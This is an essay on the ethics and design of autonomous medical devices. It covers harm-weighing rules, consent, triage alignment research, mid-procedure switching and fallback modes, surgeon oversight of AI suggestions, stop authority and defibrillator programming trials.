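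Lazar and Graham argue that the bystander often may pull the lever but doesn't have to, a freedom they call a lesser-evil option. A requirement is harder to justify than a permission because one has to show that every alternative is wrong, as well as that the act is acceptable. Requiring an injury also endorses it more strongly than permitting it does, and so treats the victim more fully as a resource for others. Saving five lives might therefore be enough to permit killing one person but not to require it.

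Pulling the lever seems optional even for a bystander who will never see the result and will immediately forget the whole event. This counts against one of the two simpler explanations that Lazar and Graham consider, which is that pulling the lever is optional because it would be traumatic and morality does not demand such a sacrifice. A robot is much like that bystander, so if Lazar and Graham are right, a machine's lack of a conscience to burden is not enough to make pulling the lever obligatory.

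The other explanation is that the two choices are about equally good. Lazar and Graham test this with two unmarked levers and 20 people who will otherwise die. Pulling one lever kills one person and saves all 20, while pulling the other kills two people and saves only five. If doing nothing were about as good as pulling the better lever, and pulling the worse lever were clearly worse than both, then any substantial chance of picking the worse lever would make it wrong to pull either. The gamble would also look worse than in a similar case with only five lives at stake, because the difference between the good and bad results is larger. But the chance to save 20 people should justify taking a greater risk than the chance to save five.

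Lazar and Graham therefore propose a rule that lets a person reject a better act if it would impose an unreasonable burden on that person or others, or if it is better only because it benefits that person. They don't define "unreasonable", and they say they don't know how much risk the rule permits in the case of the 20 people, but a robot would need a numerical limit.

A consequentialist can reply that if pulling the lever is better, leaving it alone lets people die for no good reason. Some deontologists agree about this case. Lazar and Graham cite Helen Frowe, who argues that the bystander must turn the trolley. The objection is especially strong for machines, because a robot gains nothing from being free to do the worse thing. But on Lazar and Graham's account, the option to leave the lever alone exists for the sake of the person on the side track. If they are right, two manufacturers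 could program their robots differently for the same emergency without either being wrong, though each should tell hospitals which choice it made.

Their argument is much weaker when there is only one patient. It rests on the idea that nobody exists for the sake of others, but the clamp injures the same person it saves. If the patient would want the clamp, there is little reason to treat clamping as optional.

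### Consent

When the harm and the benefit fall on the same patient, the main issue is whether the patient accepts the trade. Consent distinguishes surgery from assault. A patient who chooses CLAMP before the operation cannot reasonably complain that the robot caused an injury instead of letting one happen. But the choice has to be specific, because someone who agrees to a gallbladder operation has not agreed to a one in five chance of bleeding to death while the robot waits for a surgeon.

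Consent makes an injury permissible but does not always make it obligatory. Lazar and Graham imagine that a trolley is heading for Bill, and that Bob has freely agreed to let a bystander divert it towards himself. Diverting it would not violate Bob's rights, but they think the bystander is probably still free to refuse, because Bob would be harmed so badly. Similarly, a patient's consent to a very dangerous operation does not oblige a surgeon to perform it. A robot in the middle of an operation differs because its task already includes keeping the patient alive.

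An unconscious patient cannot consent. In an emergency, US law generally lets doctors presume that the patient would agree to urgent treatment, unless they know of a refusal. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires doctors to act in the patient's best interests, which includes considering the patient's known wishes and values. A valid advance refusal that covers the situation is binding. A surgical robot would need a record of any relevant wishes before it started. If there were none, it could do what most patients would accept, which in the night-time case is probably the clamp. Consequentialists and deontologists can both accept this approach.

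Consequentialists and deontologists are more likely to disagree when the patient refuses. Suppose the patient is awake under local anaesthetic, understands the risk and refuses the clamp. The law in many countries lets competent adults refuse even life-saving treatment, and most deontologists would agree that the refusal rules out CLAMP, even though WITHDRAW has a higher expected harm.

Consequentialists usually support a right to refuse treatment because people tend to know their own interests best and would avoid hospitals that treated them by force. This case for respecting refusals is stronger for machines than for a single doctor. It seems to leave room for overriding a foolish refusal in secret, but a machine applies the same policy to thousands of patients, and a policy of secret overrides would be hard to hide.

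### A care robot and a patient who says no

Researchers at the universities of York and Southampton applied these ideas to a hypothetical robot that reminds people at home to take their medicine and can give it to them. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) consider what the robot should do when the person refuses.

They mapped the decision with a "decision ladder", a diagram that goes up from noticing a signal to weighing goals, then down to carrying out a task. The robot can handle the lower steps. At the top, people such as doctors, carers and patients are meant to decide whether preventing harm or respecting the refusal comes first. Engineers then turn those decisions into rules of the form "when A then B unless C".

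| Medicine | Urgency | Robot's response to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as an asthma inhaler | High | Gives the medicine and calls for support immediately |
| Critical, such as an antibiotic | Moderate or low | Waits two hours, then gives the medicine and calls for support |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Any | Does not give the medicine; calls for support after ten refusals in a row |

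Townsend and colleagues use these rules to illustrate a method and do not claim that the choices are morally correct. They had not yet interviewed patients or staff.

The rules for critical medicine are hard to defend because the robot gives it to patients who refuse, without considering whether they are competent. Treating a competent adult this way would be illegal in many countries. Hutler and colleagues suggest that a robot might not be responsible for harm that a competent adult chooses to risk, but they doubt that robots should judge whether a patient's decision is autonomous. Under a better rule, the robot would call a person as soon as a patient refused critical medicine, and would give it only if a clinician had already found the patient unable to make the decision and authorised treatment.

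The rules also leave out the possible harm of giving the medicine. Townsend and colleagues list insulin as critical, but someone with diabetes might refuse it because they have just skipped a meal. The usual dose could then cause dangerously low blood glucose, so the refusal may be a sign that the robot's plan is wrong.

The written rules also don't match the formal code. In the written rules, the robot waits two hours if the urgency is moderate, but the code applies the longer limit only if the urgency is below medium, so at medium urgency the robot has to give the medicine within a minute. This is a small slip in an illustration, but in a real home it would leave a nurse almost no time to call back.

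### When the harms fall on different patients

Suppose a hospital has one surgical robot available at night, and it can save either one patient or five others. Full aggregation means adding up the harm to everyone, which favours saving the five. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek denied that the numbers should count in themselves, because no patient would suffer more than one death. He would toss a coin, giving each of the six patients a 50% chance of being saved.

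The hospital has a good reply, because it sets its policy before anyone falls ill. If people do not know which of the six patients they will be, saving the larger group gives each a five in six chance of survival, so they should all prefer that policy to a coin toss. This is the designer's side of the moral proxy problem. The reply is less convincing to someone with a rare condition who already knows that the policy will always favour others.

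Full aggregation has a less attractive result when the harms differ in severity. If a death has a severity of 100 and a mild headache 0.1, preventing 1,001 headaches is better than saving a life. Limited aggregation avoids this by counting smaller harms only if they are serious enough compared with the larger ones. For example, a robot might ignore any injury less than a tenth as severe as the one it is competing with. If losing a leg has a severity of 40 and a broken finger 5, then:

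- three lost legs (120) outweigh one death (100);
- 25 broken fingers (125) outweigh three lost legs (120);
- one death outweighs 25 broken fingers, because a broken finger is too minor to count against a death.

The ranking is circular. The designers could avoid this by having the robot compare every injury with the worst one among all the patients who need help. If all three groups needed help, the robot would ignore the fingers and save the legs. But if the dying patient were not there, it would treat the fingers instead. Its choice between legs and fingers would depend on a patient it would not save in either case.

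Limited aggregation also leaves unclear how to treat risk. Suppose a machine can either save one patient from certain death or remove a one in 1,000 risk of death from each of 10,000 patients. If death has a severity of 100, multiplying severity by probability gives each of the 10,000 an expected harm of only 0.1. That is too small to count against 100, so the machine saves the one patient. But about ten of the others will then die, and each of those deaths is serious enough to count against the death of the one. Designers would have to decide whether to apply the limit to each patient's risk or to the injuries that result.

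A consequentialist would still add up every harm, but would widen the severity scale so that no realistic number of headaches could outweigh a death. This seems the more practical solution for a machine, although it doesn't answer people who think no number of headaches could matter as much as a life.

### Matching a machine to a medic

Even medics who agree about the numbers may disagree about whom to treat first. DARPA, the US military research agency, accepts in its In the Moment programme that such disagreements may have no agreed solution. The programme's announced aim was to measure how closely algorithms match trusted human decision-makers (DARPA, 2022). Its manager, Matt Turek, pointed out that conventional tests of AI need an agreed right answer. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a numerical alignment score that would help people decide how far to trust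 an algorithm. The work began with triage for small military units, as planned in *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (DARPA, 2023).

The researchers describe each decision-maker by a set of attributes. In the dataset from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), each scenario offers choices that show a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. *ALIGN* (2025) lists six attributes in that dataset, including fairness, utilitarianism and moral desert. In one of its scenarios, a thief has the more serious injuries, and a language model that isn't asked to match a particular person chooses to treat the thief first because of those injuries.

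Kitware, one of the contractors, describes its system in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). A language model scores each option on the attributes, and a separate calculation then produces the recommendation. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the system selects the option closest to the target person's attributes.

The evaluation team tested four attributes: how much a medic favours patients who were not to blame for the situation, favours members of their own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. McVay, de Visser and colleagues report in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* that aligned systems matched their targets better than an unadjusted system on all four attributes, and on combinations of attributes taken from real participants.

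The team recruited 75 military participants, 52 of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. The team assessed each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions from a system aligned with a similar profile, one aligned with a very different profile, and an unadjusted one. Participants tended to trust a system more if its decisions were closer to their own, with correlations of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. When they had to choose between the aligned and unadjusted systems, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

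These results support the basic idea, but a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. The 85% figure comes from choices between two machines, so it does not show how often medics would let a machine decide for them. Kitware separately gives 85% as DARPA's target for the share of decisions that people delegate, up from 60% in the first phase. British military medics took part in further trials in October 2025, but the programme's second phase has moved from triage to cybersecurity.

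Closely matching a medic's preferences also doesn't make a decision acceptable. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers, including enemies, are treated. A system that accurately copied a medic's preference for their own unit could break that rule. The programme's method therefore needs limits on which preferences a machine may copy. It may be better suited to treating a single patient, where the machine could match the patient's preferences instead of the medic's. McVay and colleagues mention a related use, helping a patient's advocate take the patient's priorities into account.

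### Leaving the decision to an algorithm

A machine might always choose as a good medic would and still be the wrong thing to make the decision. The philosopher Linda Eggert argued in 2023 that there is a moral reason against "autonomised harming", which means letting an algorithm decide whether and whom to harm. Eggert wrote about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, but the argument also applies to medical machines:

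1. Moral decisions call for the ability to recognise what matters morally, to reason about conflicts and unfamiliar situations, and to care about doing the right thing.
2. Current AI systems lack this ability. Even one that follows moral rules perfectly does not follow them for moral reasons.
3. People owe it to each other to leave moral decisions to agents that can want to do the right thing. This is why nobody would appoint a psychopath as a judge.
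4. There is therefore a reason not to let algorithms decide whether to harm people, although other reasons may outweigh it.

The third step is most convincing when a suitable person is available to decide. An implanted defibrillator has no time to consult anyone when a heart stops, and switching it off would not give the decision to someone wiser. Townsend and colleagues would also say that their robot only carries out a choice that people have already made. That reply is fair for a fixed rule, though the people who wrote the rule never saw the patient. It is weaker for a system that learned its own rule or faces a situation nobody foresaw.

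The second step needs updating because language models can now identify the moral considerations in a triage case and give reasons for a choice. They therefore have at least some of the abilities in the first step. It is much harder to establish whether they care about doing the right thing, because a model can give good reasons without caring about them.

The comparison with a psychopath also combines two worries, since people would expect a psychopathic judge to have bad motives and make bad decisions. If a device had a long record of harming fewer patients than doctors do, many patients would reasonably prefer it. A patient who knowingly chose it would seem to give up any claim to have a human decide. Eggert's argument is therefore strongest for patients who had no choice, such as casualties in triage.

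Many people also worry that nobody would be responsible when an algorithm harms someone. Eggert replies that victims can be entitled to compensation even if nobody is morally to blame, and that it would be wrong to accept more harm just to have someone to punish. This seems right, so a gap in responsibility is not enough to justify using a more dangerous human instead.

Eggert's most unusual concern is that delegating an act to a machine might make a forbidden act permissible. Many people think it is wrong to push someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley, even to save five lives. If it is wrong partly because of the attitude of the person who pushes, a robot might do the same thing without that part of the wrong. Eggert suggests basing a machine's limits on the rights of its potential victims instead. A robot that killed one patient for organs would violate that patient's rights, whatever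 the robot's internal state.

The loophole also closes if a robot must follow the duties of the clinician who uses it, as Hutler and colleagues require. But this works only if someone knows what the robot will do. A learning system managing a whole ward could come to neglect one very ill patient because that improved the average outcome, even if nobody intended it. Its designers would have to rule that out explicitly.

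## When is stopping or easing off partway worse than finishing?

The choices described so far all come before the device acts. But a device keeps taking measurements while it works, and a new reading can make a milder course look better when a stronger one is already partway done. Mid-execution de-escalation means switching to the milder course, or stopping altogether, after the stronger one has begun. This is often the cautious choice, but it can harm the patient more than either course would have if followed from start to finish.

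### A half-finished action

Suppose the surgical robot starts to burn a vessel shut and stops halfway. The heat has weakened the wall without sealing it, so the vessel may tear and bleed faster than before. The robot can still withdraw and call a surgeon, but the 5% chance of death while waiting was estimated for the vessel before the burn. The robot needs a new estimate, which will probably be higher.

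Stopping or reducing a drug can cause similar problems. If an anaesthesia system lightens the anaesthetic because blood pressure is falling, the patient may wake with the wound open. Some drugs that keep blood pressure up wear off within minutes, so a pump that stops giving one because the dose seems too high may cause blood pressure to collapse. Insulin has the opposite problem. A dose already under the skin keeps working for hours, so stopping the pump reduces the effect much less than it seems to.

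Transition harm is harm caused by the change of course itself, such as blood loss while the robot swaps instruments. It is often the least certain number in the calculation because most trials compare complete treatments. They show how patients do on treatment A or treatment B, but not how they do when a doctor abandons A halfway and starts B. Designers have to estimate transition harm from simulations, animal experiments or expert judgment. Leaving it out for lack of a good figure has the same effect as setting it to zero.

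### The switching rule

A machine should change course only if

remaining harm of continuing > harm of the milder course + transition harm

where all three are expected harms, counted from the present moment.

Suppose that halfway through the burn, a sensor shows that a nerve is closer than the robot had estimated. Finishing the burn now has an expected harm of 12. The milder course is to press on the vessel until the blood clots, which has an expected harm of 10 if the vessel wall is sound. Changing instruments while a weakened wall bleeds adds another 6. (These numbers are invented.)

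| Expected harm of finishing | Expected harm of switching | Less harmful course |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 + 6 = 16 | Finish |
| 20 | 10 + 6 = 16 | Switch |

A robot that ignores the transition compares 12 for finishing with 10 for the alternative, and switches. Both scores are correct, but the transition adds 6, so the robot does 16 units of harm when it could have done 12. If the nerve were even closer and finishing scored 20, switching would be right and would save 4 units.

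The rule ignores any harm the burn has already done, because the patient has suffered that harm whatever the robot does next. A robot that counted it against finishing would stop too easily. Continuing because of the effort already made is the opposite mistake, known as the sunk-cost fallacy.

A machine that considers only finishing or switching immediately can miss the best option, because transition harm can change from one moment to the next. Suppose finishing would score 20 and switching immediately would score 16. If the robot first took 30 seconds to finish sealing one side of the vessel, it would do 2 units of harm but reduce the transition harm from 6 to 1. Switching after that would bring the total to 2 + 10 + 1 = 13.

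### Why noisy scores cause repeated switching

Sensor readings vary from second to second even when the patient's condition doesn't, and the scores vary with them. A machine that recalculates often and always picks the option with the lower score can keep switching back and forth.

Suppose a machine starts on the better of two courses, which does 2 units less harm than the other. It then compares them ten more times, each time switching to whichever looks better. Each estimate of the difference has a new, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 4 units. The worse course will look better in 31% of the comparisons, and the machine will change course about four times on average. If each change does 6 units of harm, the changes add about 25 units, far more than the 2-unit difference between the courses.

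Alan Winfield's experiment with small wheeled robots produced this kind of behaviour by accident. The robot always rescued a single robot from a virtual hole, but sometimes dithered when two needed rescuing. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) presented the experiment as a proof of principle.

As Winfield explains on Robohub, the researchers deliberately gave the rescuer no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists and not engineers should write such a rule. They also arranged the robots so that the rescuer would detect both at about the same time. The results of the 33 runs were:

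| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Rescued both | 3 |
| Rescued one | 16 |
| Rescued neither | 14 |

In the runs where the rescuer saved neither robot, it had enough time to save one. Videos showed that it sometimes started towards one, detected the other almost immediately and turned round, which left too little time to reach either.

The rescuer saved 22 robots in all. If it had picked one at random in each run and kept going, it would presumably have saved at least one each time, or at least 33 in total. The researchers did not test that policy in this experiment, and saving two wheeled robots from an imaginary hole is very different from treating a patient. But the experiment does show that a machine can choose a reasonable action at every moment and still do worse than if it had picked at random and stuck with its choice.

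### Margins, commitment points and planned exits

The simplest way to reduce repeated switching is to require a margin before changing course. A thermostat does this by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, so that it doesn't switch on and off all day. If the machine in the example above changes course only when the other course looks better by more than 6 units, the average number of changes falls from about four to about 0.3.

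The margin has to cover the transition harm, and designers may add something for noise. That addition can make the robot continue when switching would do less harm. If the alternative scores 10, and the margin is 6 units for the transition plus 4 for noise, the robot would stop burning the vessel only if finishing scored more than 20. If finishing really scored 19, the robot would carry on and do 3 units more harm than it would by switching.

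The average of four independent readings has half the noise of a single reading, so the machine can use a smaller margin. But averaging makes the machine slower to react to a real change, and it doesn't help if a faulty sensor gives the same wrong reading every time.

A commitment point is a stage after which the machine finishes what it has started. Airline pilots use one on take-off. Above a certain speed, they normally continue even if an engine fails, because too little runway remains to stop. A surgical robot could check everything again just before it cuts a vessel, then continue after the cut until the vessel is sealed.

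This is the switching rule worked out in advance. If the transition harm rises to 30 once the vessel is open, switching to a course that scores 10 makes sense only if finishing scores more than 40. That may be so rare that the designers decide to rule out switching after the commitment point. The machine then has less to calculate in an emergency, but it will persist in a serious mistake if the rare case occurs. Keeping a very high threshold for switching would be safer than banning it.

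Planned exits make leaving less harmful instead of less frequent. The designers divide the procedure into stages that each end in a stable state, and decide beforehand what the machine should do if it has to leave in the middle of one. For example, the robot could place a loose loop around the vessel before burning it, ready to pull tight. Suppose the loop does 0.5 units of harm to every patient but reduces the transition harm from 6 to 1. In a case where finishing scores 20, the loop prevents 5 units of harm, so placing it in every patient reduces average harm only if such cases make up more than a tenth of operations.

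Planned exits seem the best of the three where they are available, because margins and commitment points both work by making the machine slower to correct an error. None of the three helps if the machine cannot detect the error. Suppose a slipped probe makes a patient's blood pressure look low and a pump responds by raising the dose. The pump's score for continuing comes from the same probe, so the score will look fine however often the pump recalculates it. The signal to stop has to come from something other than the score.

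### Fallback modes

Regulators deal with this problem by asking what a device does when its sensors or control software can no longer be trusted. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that automatically adjust treatment in response to measurements from the patient's body. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) lists automated anaesthesia, mechanical ventilation and systems that warm or cool the patient among the guidance's examples. Parts of the guidance may also apply to implants such as pacemakers, though these raise further issues that it does not cover.

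The guidance says that some devices may need to monitor their own sensors to detect a fault or a gradual drift in calibration and "revert to back up sensors or fallback modes as appropriate". Drift and outright sensor failure were added late to its list of risks. Al-Faruque reports that GE asked for drift to be included and Medtronic asked for sensor failure. Drift is harder to handle because a drifting sensor still produces plausible numbers, which makes the problem less obvious than a dead sensor.

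*Keeping the Patient in the Loop* (Lenz, 2022) describes the safety features in the 2021 draft, which include fallback modes for unsafe conditions, alarms, data logging, and limits on both the rate of delivery and the total amount over time. A limit on the total works even when the control software is wrong and doesn't detect a problem. The draft also calls for clear criteria for starting and stopping automated therapy. Without them, a loose cable could make a device alternate between automatic control and fallback, much like the robot that dithered.

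IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing these controllers, also provides for fallback modes. The least harmful fallback depends on the treatment, so no standard or general guidance can specify one for every device. A ventilator can't simply stop, so it might continue at a fixed rate. Some insulin pumps suspend delivery when glucose is falling too low.

The best fallback also depends on how soon help will come. Suppose a pump delivering a drug to support blood pressure loses its sensor. Stopping the drug would do 8 units of harm. Holding the last rate does no harm at first, but adds 0.5 units a minute as the patient's needs change. Holding is less harmful if someone arrives in under 16 minutes, so it is clearly the better choice in an intensive care unit but may not be at a forward military base.

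Lenz notes that the draft recommends testing under the worst conditions designers can foresee, including tests that connect the real device to a simulated patient. These tests are a good way to study transitions because engineers can disconnect the sensor at every stage of treatment without hurting anyone. However, the results depend on the simulated patient's accuracy, and a simulation built to represent steady treatment may be least accurate just after a sudden stop.

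### A surgical robot that loses power

A device that loses power stops whether or not its designers planned how it should stop. On 4 February 2026, Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon (2026) asked the FDA in a *Citizen Petition* to seek a recall of the da Vinci 5, a surgical robot made by Intuitive. A surgeon controls this robot throughout, so it does not decide which harm to accept, but the reports in the petition are useful evidence of what can happen when a machine stops with its instruments inside a patient.

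The three petitioners are officers of Harmed Americans for Reform in Medical-Device Safety, an advocacy group that campaigns on device injuries. They searched the FDA's public database of device problems for da Vinci products, using terms such as "shutdown" and "power problem" and then further keywords, and found 2,435 reports in total. The FDA had received 928 of these after 1 January 2025, and 50 of those 928 carried the da Vinci 5's clearance number. The petitioners read the 50 and judged that at least 17, and possibly as many as 35, described the problem.

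The reports they quote describe several kinds of transition harm:

- During a dissection around large blood vessels in the chest, the screens went black and the arms "were frozen in place and could not be removed" while the robot restarted.
- After a power cut, staff restarted a robot that had a needle-holding instrument in the patient's abdominal wall. The camera image came back upside down and the surgeon could not control the arms.
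- A robot shut down while the surgeon was using an electrical instrument, which went on delivering energy for two or three seconds after the surgeon's foot had left the pedal.
- One patient had to go to a different hospital after staff failed to finish the operation with a second robot.

In the da Vinci 5, the device that inflates the abdomen with gas shares a power supply with the vision system. A power failure can therefore cut off the surgeon's view and let the space around the instruments collapse. More generally, a fallback mode that depends on the same part as normal operation can fail along with it.

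Some teams had an alternative. In one case, staff switched the part of the robot that holds the arms to manual mode, detached it from the patient and finished the operation with ordinary keyhole surgery. According to several of the other reports, the patient was not injured.

The petition is much better evidence that these events happen than of how often or why. It gives no total number of da Vinci 5 operations to compare with the 17 to 35 reports, and that wide range shows how hard the reports are to interpret. The true count could be higher because some reports lack the right clearance number. Intuitive's engineers could not reproduce the fault from the chest operation, so the hospital's power supply may not have been the cause. The petitioners also warn that an arm may move by itself inside a patient after a restart, but the report they cite describes an upside-down camera view, and the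 part they quote mentions no arm movement.

According to *Citizen Petition*, Intuitive had already acknowledged in a December 2024 letter to customers that fluctuations in a hospital's power supply could interrupt the system repeatedly and damage its circuit boards. The company recommended unplugging the equipment daily, following a routine for resetting the circuit breakers, or using an external backup supply. The petitioners object that this leaves the solution to hospitals. They want faster recovery and seamless backup power built into the robot, and say its existing battery doesn't solve the problem. Their objection is reasonable whatever the true failure rate, because power cuts are foreseeable and a built-in safeguard doesn't depend on anyone remembering to unplug a cable.

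### Is a person a safe exit?

Handing over to a person is the most common planned way for an autonomous system to stop partway, but the handover itself can harm the patient. The person needs time to catch up and may make the wrong decision.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review, proposes a test called recoverability, which is whether a person can recognise that the system has failed, interrupt it and rescue the patient before the error becomes irreversible. These steps happen one after another, so their times add up. If a surgeon needs 20 seconds to see the problem, 15 to take control and 60 to stop the bleeding, a handover is safe only if the patient can wait at least 95 seconds.

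A 2026 experiment suggests that the first step is unreliable. Morais and colleagues showed 19 surgeons still images from robotic gallbladder operations, with overlays that suggested where to cut. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (61%), according to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a newsletter for surgeons. They accepted correct suggestions only modestly more often, at 77%.

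The surgeons' overall accuracy was 65.4%. These percentages fit a total of 160 correct suggestions and 71 wrong ones, so accepting every suggestion would have given an accuracy of 69%, slightly higher than the surgeons achieved by reviewing them.

But the measure counts every error equally. The surgeons prevented 28 wrong cuts that accepting every suggestion would have allowed, but they also rejected 37 good suggestions. Their review therefore did more good than harm if a wrong cut is more than about 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a good suggestion. A wrong cut is surely worse than that, since it can injure the bile duct, while rejecting a good suggestion may delay the operation by only a few seconds. Review by a surgeon is worth having, but a hospital should not expect it to catch most errors.

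The experiment is also a limited test of handovers. The overlays came from a mock AI, and a surgeon in a real operation can move the camera or touch the tissue before cutting. The reported figures also don't include how often the same surgeons would have chosen a wrong line without any suggestion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, shows why that comparison matters. When the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), but doctors who did not see it made the same error in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance, and much of what looks like deference may be because some cases are hard for both doctors and AI.

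A study of 27 radiologists is more convincing because it compared the same readers with right and wrong suggestions. They rated mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI, and the first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from about 80% to 20% for inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones. A hospital that puts its most senior surgeon on call would reduce the problem but not remove it.

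AI can also help surgeons choose where to cut. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026) asked 20 surgeons to draw an incision line on images from stomach operations. With an overlay that marked the pancreas and nearby vessels, the odds of an unsafe line fell by 75%. The surgeons always drew the line without help first, then redrew it on the same case, so some of the improvement may have come from the second try. Most of them had led very few of these operations.

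The overlay in Ishibayashi and colleagues' experiment marked the anatomy and left the decision to the surgeon, while the gallbladder overlays suggested a decision. This may explain part of the difference in results, although the first system worked and the second had errors planted in it. It also suggests that a machine handing over control should show the patient's condition and what it has already done before giving its own recommendation. A machine usually hands over because something has gone wrong, which is when its recommendation is least reliable.

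*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. Similarly, if a surgeon can accept a robot's plan with one button but has to detach three arms to reject it, the surgeon will probably accept too many bad plans.

Practice should also help. Lenz reports that the FDA's draft recommends training in which clinicians experience complacency and loss of awareness and practise responding when the automation fails. Such training seems more useful than a warning in the manual, but it takes staff time, and skills fade if real handovers are rare.

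### Keeping the authority to stop

A surgical robot should obey an order to stop, even though freezing in place can be the most harmful thing it does. If finishing has an expected harm of 12 and stopping 16, the switching rule favors finishing. But the person giving the order may have seen something the sensors missed, and then the 12 is wrong. If the robot obeyed only when its own score also favored stopping, no one could stop it in the cases where stopping it mattered most.

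A better solution is for the robot always to obey "stop" by starting a safe exit instead of freezing. Suppose that freezing halfway through a burn does 40 units of harm and a planned exit does 16. Finishing does 12 units if the person who says "stop" is mistaken about the danger and 60 if they are right.

| | Person is right | Person is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Robot ignores the order and finishes | 60 | 12 |
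| Robot freezes | 40 | 40 |
| Robot makes a safe exit | 16 | 16 |

If the robot can only freeze, obeying reduces expected harm only if the person is right more than 58% of the time. With a safe exit, that threshold falls to 8%. A safe exit makes it much safer to give people authority over the robot, because a mistaken order then adds only 4 units of harm instead of 28.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of factory machines, distinguishes a stop that cuts the power immediately from a controlled stop, in which the machine keeps power until it has come to rest. A medical robot could have both. The ordinary stop button would begin a controlled exit from the procedure, and a second control would cut the power at once in case the exit itself went wrong. The arms would also need a mechanical release that works without power, or cutting the power could trap the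 instruments inside the patient.

"Safe exit" could become an excuse for carrying on. To prevent this, people should choose and test the exits before the robot is used, and the robot should not be able to create a new one after receiving the order. An exit should switch off cutting and burning first, unless a few more seconds of sealing is the tested way to leave that stage safely. Each exit also needs a time limit, and the screen should show what the robot is doing and how long it will take, so the surgeon can decide whether to let it finish or use the second control.

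## What have trials of self-acting devices shown about these rules?

Few of the decision rules described so far have been tested in randomised trials on patients. The best evidence comes from implanted defibrillators and insulin pumps, which follow simple rules with thresholds that doctors can change. Researchers have also trained software to choose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. This software has many more options than a defibrillator, but nobody has yet shown that patients do better when it chooses their treatment.

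### How long should a defibrillator wait?

A defibrillator treats the patient when the heart beats faster than a set rate for a set time. It can deliver a shock or first try antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small pulses that often restores a normal rhythm without pain.

The rate and the delay determine which mistakes the device makes. If it acts too readily, it will sometimes treat a fast rhythm that is not life-threatening, which cardiologists call inappropriate therapy. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* notes that needless shocks are painful, can set off a dangerous rhythm and can increase the risk of death. If the device waits too long, the patient may faint and be injured, or die.

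Doctors used to favour speed because they assumed that every fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers needed immediate treatment. In 2012, Arthur Moss and colleagues published MADIT-RIT, a trial that tested this assumption. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients who had not yet had a dangerous arrhythmia to one of three ways of programming the device, and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

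| Programming | When the device treats (beats per minute) | Patients with inappropriate therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199; after 1 second at 200 or more | 20% | 34 of 514 (6.6%) |
| High-rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 4% | 16 of 500 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199; after 12 seconds at 200–249; after 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 5% | 21 of 486 (4.3%) |

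*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that patients with high-rate programming had less than half the death rate of those with conventional programming (hazard ratio 0.45). The death rate was also lower with delayed programming than with conventional programming, but that difference could be due to chance.

The device could still respond quickly in some emergencies under the new settings. With the delayed setting, it waited a minute when the heart was beating at 180 beats per minute, when many patients are still conscious and waiting is least likely to do harm, but only 2.5 seconds at 250.

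Appropriate therapies, those for genuine ventricular arrhythmias, also became less common. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (MADIT-RIT, 2012) takes this as a sign that many of the slower arrhythmias stop by themselves. A device's log cannot show this, because it records every arrhythmia that ended after treatment as a success. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* similarly argues that when a wearable defibrillator stops an arrhythmia, this shows that the treatment worked technically, but not that the patient would otherwise have died. MADIT-RIT avoided this problem by comparing average results between groups, which does not require knowing what would have happened to any one patient.

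The reason for the fall in deaths is less clear. The American College of Cardiology called the results hypothesis-generating and suggested that pacing, long considered nearly harmless, might be dangerous for some patients. Two years later, *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator* (Kutyifa, Olshansky and colleagues, 2014) still described the cause as incompletely evaluated. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* reports that an earlier trial, MADIT II, linked inappropriate shocks to a doubled risk of death. But most of those shocks were for fast rhythms from the upper chambers, which are more common in sicker patients, so the shocks may not have caused all the extra deaths. The high-rate and conventional groups in MADIT-RIT had only 50 deaths between them, so the true reduction could be anywhere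 from about 15% to 76%.

Other studies support waiting, but they do not confirm how much it improves survival. PREPARE, which came before MADIT-RIT, compared its patients with those in older studies. Slower and less aggressive programming reduced the share of patients shocked in the first year from 17% to 9%, without more fainting from arrhythmias. ADVANCE III randomly assigned patients to devices that needed either 18 fast beats out of 24 or 30 out of 40 before treating. The longer count led to fewer inappropriate shocks but did not significantly increase fainting or reduce deaths.

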